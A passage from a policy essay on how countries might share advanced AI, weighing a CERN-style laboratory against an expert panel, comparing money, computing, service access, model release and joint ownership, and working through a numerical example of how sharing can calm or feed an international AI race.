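In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. He argues that CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and that particle physics differs from AI research, which is spread over many places. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts meet regularly to assess what scientists know. Such a body would need far less money and equipment.

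CERN's promise to do no military work supports his doubts, because a frontier AI laboratory could hardly make the same promise credibly. The blueprint lists defence planning as one reason for countries to have their own models. A laboratory that only ran a scientific predictor might resemble CERN more closely, since it could refuse military questions.

However, Frazier was writing about research into AI's risks, and he agrees that countries can gather scarce data, computing and expertise more easily by working together. An expert panel could tell governments what a predictor can do, but it couldn't answer a biologist's question. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does work similar to what he wanted.

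### What has money or users in late 2026

Commercial services and open-weight models have by far the most users. By the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times. Neither gives a foreign government any say over what the developer does next.

Public computing programmes also have funding, but NAIRR and the UK's programme mainly serve researchers in the countries that pay for them. The EU's public supercomputers come closest to a working international pool. The largest one named in the blueprint, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 graphics processors.

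Support for poorer countries consists mostly of smaller pledges. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners jointly announced £80 million for AI in Africa. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 later announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory for local AI developers. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues judged that no existing scheme was large or inclusive enough to count as comprehensive and global, and the voluntary charter from India doesn't change that.

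The joint laboratories are still proposals. LawZero, with C$300 million from Canada and Germany, may be the closest funded project to the blueprint. Funding a developer doesn't by itself give a country a share of the system's answers, so the two governments would do well to negotiate one before the system works.

### Three tests

| What countries share | Does it survive a change of government in the host country? | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Does it reach researchers without local infrastructure? |
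|---|---|---|---|
| Money | only what the donor has already paid | not directly | yes, if the recipient spends it on laboratories |
| Computing | delivered processors do, cloud credits may not | yes, if nobody checks what users train | only if they have skilled staff |
| Use through a service | no | least, while the safeguards work | if they have internet access and can test answers |
| The model itself | yes, but the copy ages | most, because nobody can recall it | only if someone runs it for them |
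| Joint ownership | yes, if a treaty protects members and several countries host it | more with each copy | mainly in member countries |

Providing the model as a service is the safest arrangement but gives the least permanent access, while publishing the model is the least safe and gives the most permanent access. Only joint ownership, with the model kept at a few secure sites, could do reasonably well on both. Members could let outsiders query the model through a service without giving them a copy.

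The researchers with the least equipment still need help. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of the region's urban residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Most scientists work in cities, so paying for experiments may be a bigger problem for them than getting online. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming, which are useful on their own and carry little risk.

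### Does sharing calm a race or feed it?

Countries may cut corners on safety if they think that whoever builds powerful AI first will take all the gains. Sharing AI could make such a race less intense, because losing would do a country less harm. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could also intensify it, because a country that receives advanced technology has a better chance of winning.

Sharing AI technology can draw a country into a race it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the winner gains 100, the loser gets nothing and entering the race costs 20. A country with a 15% chance of winning stays out, because its expected return from entering is 15 − 20 = −5. If the leader shares chips or training methods that raise that country's chance to 30%, the expected return becomes 30 − 20 = 10, so the country enters.

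Now suppose the leader also offers benefits worth 15 to any country that stays out of the race. Accepting them is better than racing, which is worth 10. But if the country would get the same benefits after racing and losing, racing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 15 − 20 = 20.5, so it races. The leader must therefore give the benefits only to countries that stay out, and someone must be able to check that they have.

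The country must also believe the promise. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader will break the promise, the offer is worth only 9, and racing is again slightly better. A promise that might be dropped after the next election therefore does little to slow a race.

In this example, sharing a predictor's answers is much safer than sharing the means to build one. The answers can be very useful to a country without improving its chance of winning, as long as the operator restricts questions about AI design.

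Opponents in leading countries object that sharing subsidises competitors. Chips and engineers sent abroad are unavailable to the best developers at home, which could slow progress. Dennis and colleagues add that poorer countries might lose too, if the delayed discoveries would have spread to them anyway. The objection is weaker when the leading country shares queries, because a 10% reserve uses some of the operator's capacity but doesn't equip a rival. Sharing can also bring the leading country's companies new customers.

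Recipients have more reason to worry about dependence. A government that reorganises its medical research around a foreign predictor could be worse off after losing access than if it had never had it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could exploit this by threatening to end the service unless the other country changed an unrelated policy. The leading country could even restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction as a favour.

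The terms of an agreement can make this better or worse. Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that would require a country to use the provider's cloud service or forbid it to develop competing models. A ban on building a predictor without safeguards would protect everyone, but a ban on building any predictor would mainly protect the supplier and leave the country with no fallback if the supplier raised its price or changed its mind.
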